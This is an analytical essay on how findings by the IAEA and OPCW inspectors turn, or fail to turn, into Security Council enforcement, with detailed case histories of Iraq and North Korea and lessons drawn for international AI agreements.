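# What happens after inspectors confirm a violation: nuclear and chemical weapons cases and their lessons for AI agreements

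## How the two regimes are meant to turn a finding into a consequence

The nuclear regime rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear powers. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The chemical regime rests on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans chemical weapons for all parties, including the five nuclear powers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the convention and sends inspectors to check that states comply.

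Neither organisation has an army or can order an embargo. The UN Security Council (the Council) can order one, but any of its five permanent members can veto the resolution. Advocates of international agreements on advanced artificial intelligence often take the IAEA as their model. An agreement that copied the IAEA's inspections would probably still depend on the Council to respond when an inspection found a breach.

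Turning a finding into a consequence takes four acts, which different people perform under different rules. News coverage tends to run them together. Inspectors detect something. A governing body of states judges whether it amounts to non-compliance, then decides whether to refer the case to the Security Council. If it does, the Council enforces or fails to. Verification covers more than the inspectors' work. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, which means gathering data, from verification, which involves a judgement, "made at the political level", on whether a party is complying.

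| Step | Nuclear regime | Chemical regime |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Inspectors report through the Director General; no vote | Technical Secretariat reports; no vote |
| Judging | Board of Governors (35 states), by a majority of those voting | Executive Council (41 states), by two-thirds of all its members, or the Conference of all parties, by two-thirds of those voting if consensus fails |
| Referring | Board of Governors, by the same majority | Executive Council or Conference, by the same majorities |
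| Enforcing | Security Council: nine of fifteen votes and no veto | Security Council: nine of fifteen votes and no veto |

### The nuclear route

The 1956 Statute of the IAEA sets out the nuclear procedure in Article XII.C. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff and "shall thereupon transmit the report" to the Board of Governors (the Board). This wording does not allow the Director General to hold the report back. The Board must call on the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report the matter to all member states, the Council and the UN General Assembly. Each Board member has one vote, abstentions are not counted, and no member has a veto.

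Article XII.C sets no deadline, so a referral can come long after a finding. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Reporting Iran to the Council for that breach required a separate resolution (The Express Tribune, 2026), which the Board adopted only in September 2026, fifteen months later. Diplomats at the closed meeting told Al-Monitor (2026) that 23 states voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China were outvoted on the Board, but either could veto a resolution on the same facts in the Council.

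States have never agreed on what "non-compliance" means. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, found this surprising because the Board had by then reported six states: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). In *IAEA safeguards*, Carlson (2022) interprets the term as a material breach, meaning the violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. The clearest case is diversion, the use of nuclear material for a weapon. But the diplomats who negotiated the standard safeguards agreement in the early 1970s knew that inspectors were unlikely to find a finished bomb.

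The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* is the model text for its safeguards agreements. Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand any action by the state that is "essential and urgent" for verification, even while a dispute between the state and the agency is unresolved. Paragraph 19 says the Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". Suppose inspectors cannot account for some enriched uranium and the state bars them from the site where they think it went. The Board could report the state without proof that the uranium went into a weapon, because the inspectors cannot rule that out.

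That lowers the burden of proof considerably but doesn't remove it. The Board must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. According to Carlson, the negotiators wanted to protect states from referral over minor matters, and a state that wastes the opportunity gives the Board another ground for acting. He thinks the usual standard of international fact-finding, the balance of probabilities, applies, so diversion must appear more likely than not. If a state flatly refuses to cooperate, he thinks the Board can skip the question of diversion because the refusal is itself a material breach.

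The word "may" in paragraph 19 is the weak point. A government that wants to avoid a referral can read it as giving the Board discretion to keep a case in Vienna even after concluding that something is badly wrong. Carlson disagrees, arguing from the negotiating record that "may" was included to allow a report in cases of strong suspicion, and that the duty to report a definite finding remained. His reading seems the better one in law, but in practice the Board can avoid the duty by never using the word non-compliance, as it did with South Korea and Egypt, whose failures to declare nuclear work it considered very serious.

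A state can also withdraw from the NPT under Article X if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and say what the events were. The state judges for itself whether the events qualify, and nobody votes on the withdrawal. A standard safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT, so the inspectors' rights under it lapse on the day the withdrawal takes effect. The Council can use the notice period to respond if its members agree on what to do.

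### The chemical route

The OPCW divides the work among three bodies. The Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors and reports what they find. The Executive Council, whose 41 member states serve two-year terms, weighs the reports and deals with the state concerned. The Conference of the States Parties (the Conference), where every party has a vote, is above both. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the framework sophisticated and its division of responsibilities clear, which is a fair description of the rules as written.

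When a doubt about compliance arises, the Executive Council consults the state and can ask it to correct the problem within a set time. If the state does not, Article XII of the Convention allows the Conference to restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges under the Convention until it conforms. Where banned activity could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions, to the parties, but they are free to ignore the recommendation. In cases "of particular gravity" the Conference must bring the issue to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, and the Executive Council must do so directly if the case is also urgent.

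The OPCW requires larger majorities than the IAEA. Its Executive Council needs two-thirds of all members, or 28 of 41 votes, for any decision of substance, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference tries for consensus and, failing that, needs two-thirds of those present and voting. If the IAEA Board had used the Executive Council's rule in September 2026, the 23 votes for referring Iran would have been one too few.

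Under the Convention, any party may demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site on another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within twelve hours to stop it, so the suspected state has to gather the votes to block it. On every later decision, its accusers have to gather the votes to act.

### The Council

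The Council has five permanent members and ten elected to two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, every decision needs nine votes in favour. Nine votes are enough on procedural matters, such as putting an item on the agenda, so no permanent member can prevent discussion of a referred case if nine others want it. On substantive matters, any permanent member can veto a resolution by voting against it. By long practice an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member that dislikes a resolution can let it pass without endorsing it. Even without a veto, a resolution fails if seven members abstain or vote against it.

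The Charter obliges a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on coercion under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto enforcement against itself or a friendly state.

The Council's enforcement powers come from Chapter VII. It must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, finance, transport and communications or breaking off diplomatic relations, and all UN members must apply them. If it considers these inadequate, it can authorise military action under Article 42. Breach of a treaty is not one of the grounds in Article 39, so a finding by the Board or the OPCW gives the Council a reason to look at a case but does not settle whether peace is under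 threat. The Council has no duty or deadline to respond to a referral, and it can also act without a referral. For Iran, it once created an exception, the snapback procedure, under which sanctions it had lifted would return unless it voted to keep them lifted.

### What the organisations can do alone

Both organisations can impose penalties of their own even when the Council is blocked. The Board can curtail or suspend technical assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference, the yearly assembly of all IAEA members, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. The Board can also pass a matter to the Council without a finding of non-compliance, because Article III.B.4 of the Statute requires the agency to notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence.

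These penalties fit the agency the IAEA's founders had in mind. Much of its Statute deals with an organisation that would hold nuclear material, lend it out for approved projects and take it back if a borrower broke the rules. A state that has built its own centrifuges, or bought them from smugglers, has little to hand back. Suspension takes away its vote and its seat at meetings, and may well make it less willing to let inspectors in.

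The OPCW's own penalties are limited in the same way. A suspended state loses its vote or its eligibility for office and remains bound by the ban. Harsher penalties have to come from governments, acting alone or in groups, through export controls, asset freezes or bombing, which falls outside the Charter's rules. Governments can take these measures without a vote, but other states don't have to join them.

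### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé (1961) identified a weakness in this kind of arrangement in *After Detection – What?*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. In January 1961, the debate over a proposed nuclear test ban was about whether cheating could be detected, which he thought was half the problem. He argued that a government considering a violation also weighs what would follow detection, and that even a very high chance of being caught will not deter it if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). A year earlier, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), a RAND Corporation study, had argued that the violator must fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains.

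The argument fits into a line of algebra. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating, *p* the chance that inspectors detect it, *r* the chance that others respond once they have, and *C* the cost of that response to the cheat. Cheating pays when

*G* > *p* × *r* × *C*.

In a made-up example where *C* is 100, inspectors catch half of all violations (*p* = 0.5), and one in ten of those draws a response (*r* = 0.1), the expected penalty is 5. Raising *p* to 0.95 increases the penalty only to 9.5, while raising *r* to 0.5 instead increases it to 25. This calculation treats *p* and *r* as independent, but they may not be. Firmer proof might make a response more likely by removing doubt as an excuse.

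Iklé expected *r* and *C* to be low for several reasons. He thought world opinion was "so impotent" because "memory is so short". He also thought economic and political sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would be hard to sustain because the injured country might value its long-term policies more than punishing an evasion that had already succeeded. International organisations could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses.

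Iklé also did not think such sanctions would hold without military measures behind them. If the injured country only restored the position it would have had without the treaty, for example by resuming its own tests, the cheat would end up no worse off than if nobody had signed, and better off if the cheating went unnoticed. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Deterrence required a stronger response, which meant a "double sacrifice" by the injured side of higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race.

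Brad Roberts, an American defence analyst who revisited Iklé's article forty years later, thought Iklé had hardly foreseen the Council's role. By 2001 its members had become what Roberts called "the court of last resort" for non-compliance and withdrawal. He doubted that wider treaties made punishment easier, because cheating by one party to a global treaty may pose no danger to most of the others. He pointed out that Middle Eastern members of the NPT had shown little interest in North Korea, and East Asian members little in Iraq. He also noticed that governments sometimes find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to agree to sanctions. Better inspection would help a great deal if doubts about the evidence are all that hold them back, but much less if the dispute is a cover for not wanting to act.

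*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) offers some evidence for the pessimistic side. It examines violations by Germany (of the Versailles Treaty), the Soviet Union (of the treaty limiting missile defences), Iraq and North Korea. Fear of detection had some effect on Germany and Iraq, but it prevented none of the four violations. Only the Soviet case, an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, ended in peaceful compliance, and it was also the only purely bilateral one. In the other three, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. The paper concedes that its sample may be skewed, since all four cases are violations. The sample leaves out any government that weighed the likely response and decided against cheating.

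## Iraq: confirmed chemical attacks, a disarmament regime after defeat, and a war over weapons not found

In the 1980s, UN specialists confirmed that Saddam Hussein's Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, but the Security Council imposed no penalty. The UN's most intrusive disarmament effort followed in Iraq. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003, after UN inspectors had searched for nearly four months without finding a stockpile of banned weapons.

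### Chemical attacks on Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 and was on the defensive within two years. Facing large numbers of Iranian infantry, its army turned to mustard gas, which blisters the skin, eyes and lungs. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, to which both countries belonged, bans the use of chemical weapons in war but provides no inspectors and no body to judge a breach. After Iran complained to the UN in November 1983, Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar used his own authority to send four specialists from Sweden, Spain, Australia and Switzerland.

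Specialists sent by the United Nations spent six days in Iran in March 1984, and their *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General to Investigate Allegations* (1984) describes their method in detail. At Hoor-ul-Huwaizeh, an area of open desert that Iran said Iraq had bombed the day before, they found an unexploded bomb leaking around its fuse. Iranian volunteers removed the fuse and drew off the liquid while the specialists watched. Laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland both identified it as mustard gas. A second sample, from an attack reported on 17 March, proved to be tabun, a nerve agent. The evidence for tabun was a little weaker because Iranian soldiers had collected that sample and could not produce bomb fragments before the team left, but the patients' symptoms fitted a nerve agent.

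Pérez de Cuéllar had asked the team to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons and, if so, which type and on what scale. He had not asked who was responsible, and the team's conclusions did not name Iraq. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, judged in May 1984 that the team had conclusively verified one attack and lent substantial credence to Iran's allegations about at least six others.

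The Council took up the report on 30 March. The meeting lasted ten minutes, according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *2524th Meeting* (1984). The president read out a statement in which the members strongly condemned the use of chemical weapons and urged "both parties" to observe humanitarian law, without naming who had used the weapons or ordering any action.

Declassified American documents explain much of that wording. *Shaking Hands with Saddam Hussein* (Battle, 2003), a National Security Archive collection, shows that by November 1983 the United States had intelligence of "almost daily" Iraqi use of chemical weapons. Washington publicly condemned Iraq on 5 March 1984, but when asked whether this would affect its efforts to build closer relations with Baghdad, a State Department spokesman said no. On 29 March an Iraqi diplomat, Nizar Hamdoon, told the department that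 Iraq preferred a statement to a resolution. He wanted it to mention earlier resolutions and progress towards ending the war, and not to identify any country as the user. The draft contained "all three elements Hamdoon wanted", according to a memo circulating it.

Washington also told its delegates to lobby for "no decision" on an Iranian draft condemning Iraq. Battle's account is unclear about which UN body had the draft, but Iran Times reports that it was the Human Rights Commission.

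This restraint was due to the war. No permanent member wanted to punish Iraq, so none needed to cast a veto. The Reagan administration had decided that an Iranian victory would not serve American interests, and a presidential directive of 5 April 1984 called for plans "to avert an Iraqi collapse". Moscow had resumed arms deliveries to Iraq in 1982. According to Crimes of War's *Iran-Iraq War*, every permanent member except China eventually backed Iraq. Iran had little support after holding American diplomats hostage and refusing a ceasefire.

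Better evidence did not change this. In 1985 one of the original specialists examined Iranian casualties in European hospitals and again confirmed mustard gas. A mission to Iran in February and March 1986 unanimously concluded that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons "on many occasions" (vLex, *Iraqi use of chemical weapons 'on many occasions' asserted by specialists*). The Council named Iraq that March, but only in a statement. The Nation's *Iraq and Poison Gas* notes that the members balanced it with disapproval of "the prolongation of the conflict", which was aimed at Iran. No Council resolution between 1986 and 1988 named Iraq as the user (Asadzade 2024, *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*).

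By then Iraq was also bombing towns. Asadzade gives 130 dead and 8,000 injured at Sardasht in Iran in June 1987, and about 5,000 dead at Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, in March 1988. The UN Security Council responded in May by unanimously adopting *Resolution 612* (1988), which condemned the continued use of chemical weapons, told "both sides" to refrain from using them and called on states to control exports of the chemicals used to make them. A UN mission had just found that such weapons had been used in Iraq as well as in Iran, which made the even-handed wording easier to defend.

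The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 620* on 26 August 1988, six days after the ceasefire. The Council noted that attacks on Iranians had become "more intense and frequent" and promised to consider "appropriate and effective measures" if anyone used chemical weapons in future. It imposed no measures for the attacks that its own missions had confirmed.

Iraq gained from the violation. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, explained in a letter that he accepted the ceasefire partly because of "the enemy's extensive use of chemical weapons and our inability to neutralize them". Chemical weapons did not end the war alone, as Asadzade also lists exhaustion, economic trouble and the growing American presence in the Gulf among the causes. In the terms of Iklé's argument, by 1986 Iraq's violations were almost certain to be detected but very unlikely to draw a response, and Iraq intensified its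 attacks.

### The strike on Osirak

Israel had by then acted against Iraq's nuclear program without going through the UN. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. The IAEA had not found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement. On 19 June all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter". The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel.

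Israel argued that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Saddam had given Israel reason to think so in 1975, when he called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Iraq had first asked France for a type of reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and supplied a 70-megawatt research reactor instead.

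Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Osirak could have given Iraq a bomb quickly. Even a sophisticated design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Estimates of the reactor's potential annual output ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and the Iraqis expected about 2. Producing enough for one weapon would have required some 1,200 movements of radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool, watched by French technicians who filed daily reports. France could then have cut off the fuel.

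Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, thought inspectors could be fooled. Iraq had kept them out for some months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid, and it could have worked between visits or blacked out the cameras on the pretext of war. Reiter replies that French technicians stayed on site during those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His argument is persuasive about the reactor, though it relies on France remaining present and willing to act.

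Many Western officials later credited the raid with keeping Iraq from getting a bomb, and Bill Clinton called it "a really good thing". Research using Iraqi sources has weakened that view. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Her policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had meant Osirak to teach its scientists skills they would need for a later, uninspected reactor. By Reiter's figures, reproduced in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak* (2012), the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

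These accounts differ on what Iraq had before the raid. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer finds no organised programme until after the strike, and Fields quotes her description of the earlier effort as "directionless and disorganized". Both accounts can be true if the order had produced little. It is harder to know what Saddam would have done without the raid, since the war with Iran also gave him a reason to want a bomb.

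It is much clearer that outsiders could see less of Iraq's nuclear work after it lost the reactor. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that the loss "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2005). Work that France and the IAEA could have watched moved to places where neither had access.

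### How inspectors found the enrichment programme

Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light because Iraq lost a war over Kuwait. It invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the Security Council imposed a near-total trade embargo within days. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991. IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq twice a year throughout the 1980s and reported nothing amiss, because they checked only the nuclear material that Iraq declared. Some of the hidden work took place at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre they were visiting.

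After the war, inspectors had a defector's account, American satellite pictures and the right to go anywhere. In late June 1991 a team photographed trucks hurrying equipment out of a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The trucks carried calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with very large magnets. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s and then abandoned them for more efficient methods, so few analysts had thought to look for them. In July Iraq admitted working on three enrichment methods.

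On 18 July 1991 the IAEA Board made its first finding of non-compliance. The five permanent members of the Security Council jointly sponsored the draft, the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). The Board made a second finding on 13 September, after inspectors had uncovered more evidence. Later that month Iraqi forces surrounded an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to hand over documents about weapon design. In October the head of the IAEA told the Council that "the patient compilation of facts through mission after mission" would continue unless Iraq changed its attitude.

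Iraq did not admit until 1995 that, soon after invading Kuwait, it had also begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its French and Soviet reactor fuel by April 1991. The fuel was under safeguards, and the IAEA noted that the plan would have involved "a blatant and readily detectable violation", so the Iraqi leadership had been prepared to be caught. Coalition bombing stopped the work in January 1991.

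### Resolution 687 and what the inspectors destroyed

The Council set the terms of the ceasefire in resolution 687 of 3 April 1991. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and anything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. It also had to accept Kuwait's borders and return Kuwaiti property and missing people. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the chemical, biological and missile work, and the IAEA handled the nuclear work.

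The embargo stayed in place while Iraq was being disarmed. Other states would be allowed to buy Iraqi oil again once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. The Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq every sixty days, based on the "policies and practices" of the Iraqi government.

UNSCOM reported that its teams destroyed or supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent, some 3,000 tonnes of precursor chemicals and 48 long-range missiles. The IAEA began destroying the calutron magnets in October 1991 and removed the last known highly enriched uranium in early 1994. Biological weapons took longer to uncover because Iraq denied having made any. UNSCOM found from suppliers' records that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted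 producing biological agents, but it admitted loading them into bombs and missile warheads only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan that August.

Several conditions made this possible. Iraq had lost a war, and the coalition that defeated it still had aircraft in the region. The five permanent members agreed on the aim, as they had not in the 1980s. The inspectors had their own helicopters, an American U-2 spy plane on loan and a right of access that no treaty gives. A governor on the IAEA Board concluded in 1991 that "given the appropriate tools, the Agency could respond effectively to undeclared activity". Those tools had come from a military victory, and no state had ever accepted them voluntarily.

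The embargo had no end date, so it stayed until the Security Council voted to lift it, and any permanent member could block that vote. MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, calls this a "reverse veto" in *Security Council Conflicts over Sanctions* (1995). It also describes the conditions for lifting the embargo as ambiguous. Some Council members thought they included Iraq's treatment of its own people.

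That solved the problem of getting a response but created another, because a penalty gives a state a reason to comply only if complying ends it. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said publicly that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official American policy. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors from the first months and might have continued anyway, but by the late 1990s it had little to gain from stopping.

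### The cost of the sanctions

The embargo impoverished a country that had imported most of its food. The Council offered in 1991 to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food and medicine, but Baghdad rejected the terms as an infringement of its sovereignty. It accepted a later version, the oil-for-food programme, in 1996. An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker found in 2005 that Saddam's government had taken about $1.8 billion from the programme in kickbacks and surcharges.

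The death toll is still disputed. In 1995 two researchers who had worked on a survey for the UN's food agency estimated in *The Lancet* that 567,000 children had died because of sanctions. One of them, Sarah Zaidi, went back to some of the same households, found far fewer deaths and withdrew the figure in 1997.

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, ran a much larger survey in 1999. It reported that the death rate of children under five in the parts of Iraq Saddam controlled had risen from 56 per thousand births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. It calculated that about 500,000 more children had died between 1991 and 1998 than would have died if the death rate had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Richard Garfield, an American public health researcher, estimated at least 100,000 excess child deaths over a similar period and thought 227,000 more likely.

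Surveys after 2003 found no such rise in child mortality. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli compared them with the 1999 UNICEF survey in *BMJ Global Health* in 2017 and concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the UNICEF results. Iraq's health ministry had supplied the interviewers. Several surveys run under different governments agree with one another and disagree with the 1999 one, so the half-million figure is probably wrong. The embargo may still have done serious harm, because child mortality had been falling quickly before 1990 and then stopped falling. But in the late 1990s most governments accepted the UNICEF figure, which made the sanctions much harder to defend.

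### The breakdown

Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991 and kept few records of the destruction. It told UNSCOM the following year, after inspectors had found gaps in its declarations. Hussein Kamel told UN interviewers in 1995 that he had ordered everything destroyed, but UNSCOM could not confirm it. Inspectors could dig up and count bomb fragments, but they could not show that nothing remained. Meanwhile, Iraqi officials blocked doors, moved files and declared presidential palaces off limits, which made it look as if the government was hiding something.

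The IAEA was closer to finishing its work. Its director general, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, reported in October 1997 that his inspectors had seen no sign that Iraq could still make weapon-usable nuclear material. Russia wanted the Council to close the nuclear file, and the United States refused.

UNSCOM depended on governments for its experts and much of its intelligence, and the United States took advantage of this. *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported in January 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. In March the *Post* reported that American intelligence had also planted its own equipment without telling UNSCOM. Iraq had made such accusations for years, and many governments had dismissed them as excuses. Iraq had in fact obstructed the inspectors, but the reports gave its defenders on the Security Council a good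 argument against letting UNSCOM return.

By then the inspectors had left. Iraq stopped cooperating in stages during 1998, and on 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that he could not do his work. The United States and Britain began bombing on 16 December, while the Council was meeting to discuss his report, and continued for four days. They struck suspected weapons sites as well as the headquarters of Saddam's security services and elite troops. Russia recalled its ambassadors from Washington and London. IPS's *UN Still Divided Over Iraq* (April 1999) described a continuing split among the permanent members. By then, three panels under the Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim, had reviewed Iraq's disarmament, the sanctions and the missing Kuwaitis in search of a new policy.

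In resolution 1284 of December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The vote was eleven to none, with Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstaining. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked for the UN and were no longer on loan from governments. The Council could suspend the sanctions if Iraq cooperated for 120 days. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC, and it had little reason to expect punishment because three permanent members had abstained. No inspector from either body searched for hidden arms in Iraq for almost four years.

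### Resolution 1441 and the invasion

After the attacks of September 2001 the American government threatened to remove Saddam by force, and Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002. On 8 November the Security Council voted 15–0 for resolution 1441, which found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it "a final opportunity to comply" and warned of "serious consequences".

All fifteen members could vote for the resolution because they interpreted it differently. France and Russia understood that the Council would have to meet and decide again before anyone used force. The American ambassador agreed that the text contained no "automaticity", but held that it did not stop a member from acting if the Council failed to act.

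UNMOVIC, now led by Blix, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003. It found no stockpile, but it did find that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the permitted range, and Iraq began destroying them under supervision. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the IAEA, told the Council on 7 March that the agency had no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

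The gaps in the records counted against Iraq. In January Blix had told the Council about an Iraqi air force document suggesting that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs on Iran between 1983 and 1988 than it claimed. The 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. He said that without evidence to the contrary, inspectors had to assume that these quantities were unaccounted for. American and British officials treated the unaccounted-for weapons as though Iraq had hidden them.

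The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a further resolution setting a deadline, but they could not find nine votes, and France said it would veto. They withdrew the draft on 17 March and the invasion began on 20 March. The British government argued that Iraq's breach of resolution 687 had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force over Kuwait. Secretary-General Kofi Annan later called the war illegal. The Council did not condemn it, and could not have, because two of the invaders held vetoes.

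The Iraq Survey Group then searched with more access than any UN inspector had been given, including to captured scientists and files. Its first leader, David Kay, told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong". His successor, Charles Duelfer, delivered the final report that September. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The group found a few dozen old chemical shells but no sign that Iraq had resumed production.

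Duelfer also concluded that Saddam's main aim had been to escape sanctions, and that he had wanted to rebuild his weapons once they were lifted. Sanctions and inspections had therefore worked better than almost anyone outside Iraq believed. Saddam told his American interrogators that he had resisted inspections partly to keep Iran from learning how weak Iraq had become.

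## North Korea: a violation found in 1992, sanctions in 2006, and the end of UN monitoring in 2024

In 1992, while some IAEA inspectors were still dismantling Iraq's nuclear programme, others began work in North Korea. Since failing to detect the calutrons Iraq used to enrich uranium, the agency had acquired better laboratory methods, and governments were willing to show it satellite pictures. Within about three months, the inspectors had evidence that North Korea's first declaration was false. The UN Security Council ordered sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear device.

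### The plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors. It then put off its safeguards agreement until April 1992, nearly five years after the deadline, according to Fischer (1997), *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (DPRK is the abbreviation of North Korea's official name). On 4 May 1992 it sent the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material and plants. Most of the plants were at Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. They included a small reactor that had run since 1986, a much larger one under construction and a building North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

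The laboratory was a reprocessing plant, where technicians dissolve used reactor fuel and extract plutonium. North Korean officials said they had used it once, in the spring of 1990, to extract about 100 grams from damaged fuel rods, far too little for a bomb.

Inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle freshly purified plutonium, and sent the samples to laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and the United States. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, explains how the analysts dated them. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, so the count starts again from zero. After *t* years the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is roughly

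*R* = 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1.

In mid-1992, the ratio should have been about 0.16 for plutonium purified in 1989, 0.10 for 1990 and 0.05 for 1991. The IAEA's results pointed to separate operations in each of those years. Residues from different years can mix on one surface and blur the dates, but a single operation cannot leave residues of three different ages.

The analysts also compared the plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, so plutonium and waste from the same rods should contain the same share, but the shares differed. In April 1993 Hans Blix told the Council, in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), that the two were "like two gloves which don't match". There had to be other plutonium that matched the waste, and other waste that matched the plutonium. The samples also implied that the fuel had spent longer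 in the reactor than North Korea claimed, and so had held more plutonium.

North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how unevenly the fuel had burned. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the glove-box measurements. The samples could not establish the amount of extra plutonium. It was a few tens of grams at most if it came from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, but could be several kilograms if it came from the Yongbyon reactor. Albright's upper estimate was 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons, with the warning that such estimates might be high because no analyst wanted to underestimate.

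### Two waste sites

The waste could settle the question. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while extracting each kilogram produces some 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite pictures showed two places at Yongbyon where North Korea might have put it. One was an open-air site laid out like the waste site at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Later pictures showed that it had been covered with earth and planted with trees and shrubs, and that the road had been removed. The other was a building 50 metres long near the Radiochemical Laboratory. Early pictures showed two storeys, and trenches that suggested pipes running from the laboratory. In later pictures, banked-up soil hid the lower storey. IAEA officials had visited this building in September 1992, before they had the pictures, and their hosts told them it had only one storey.

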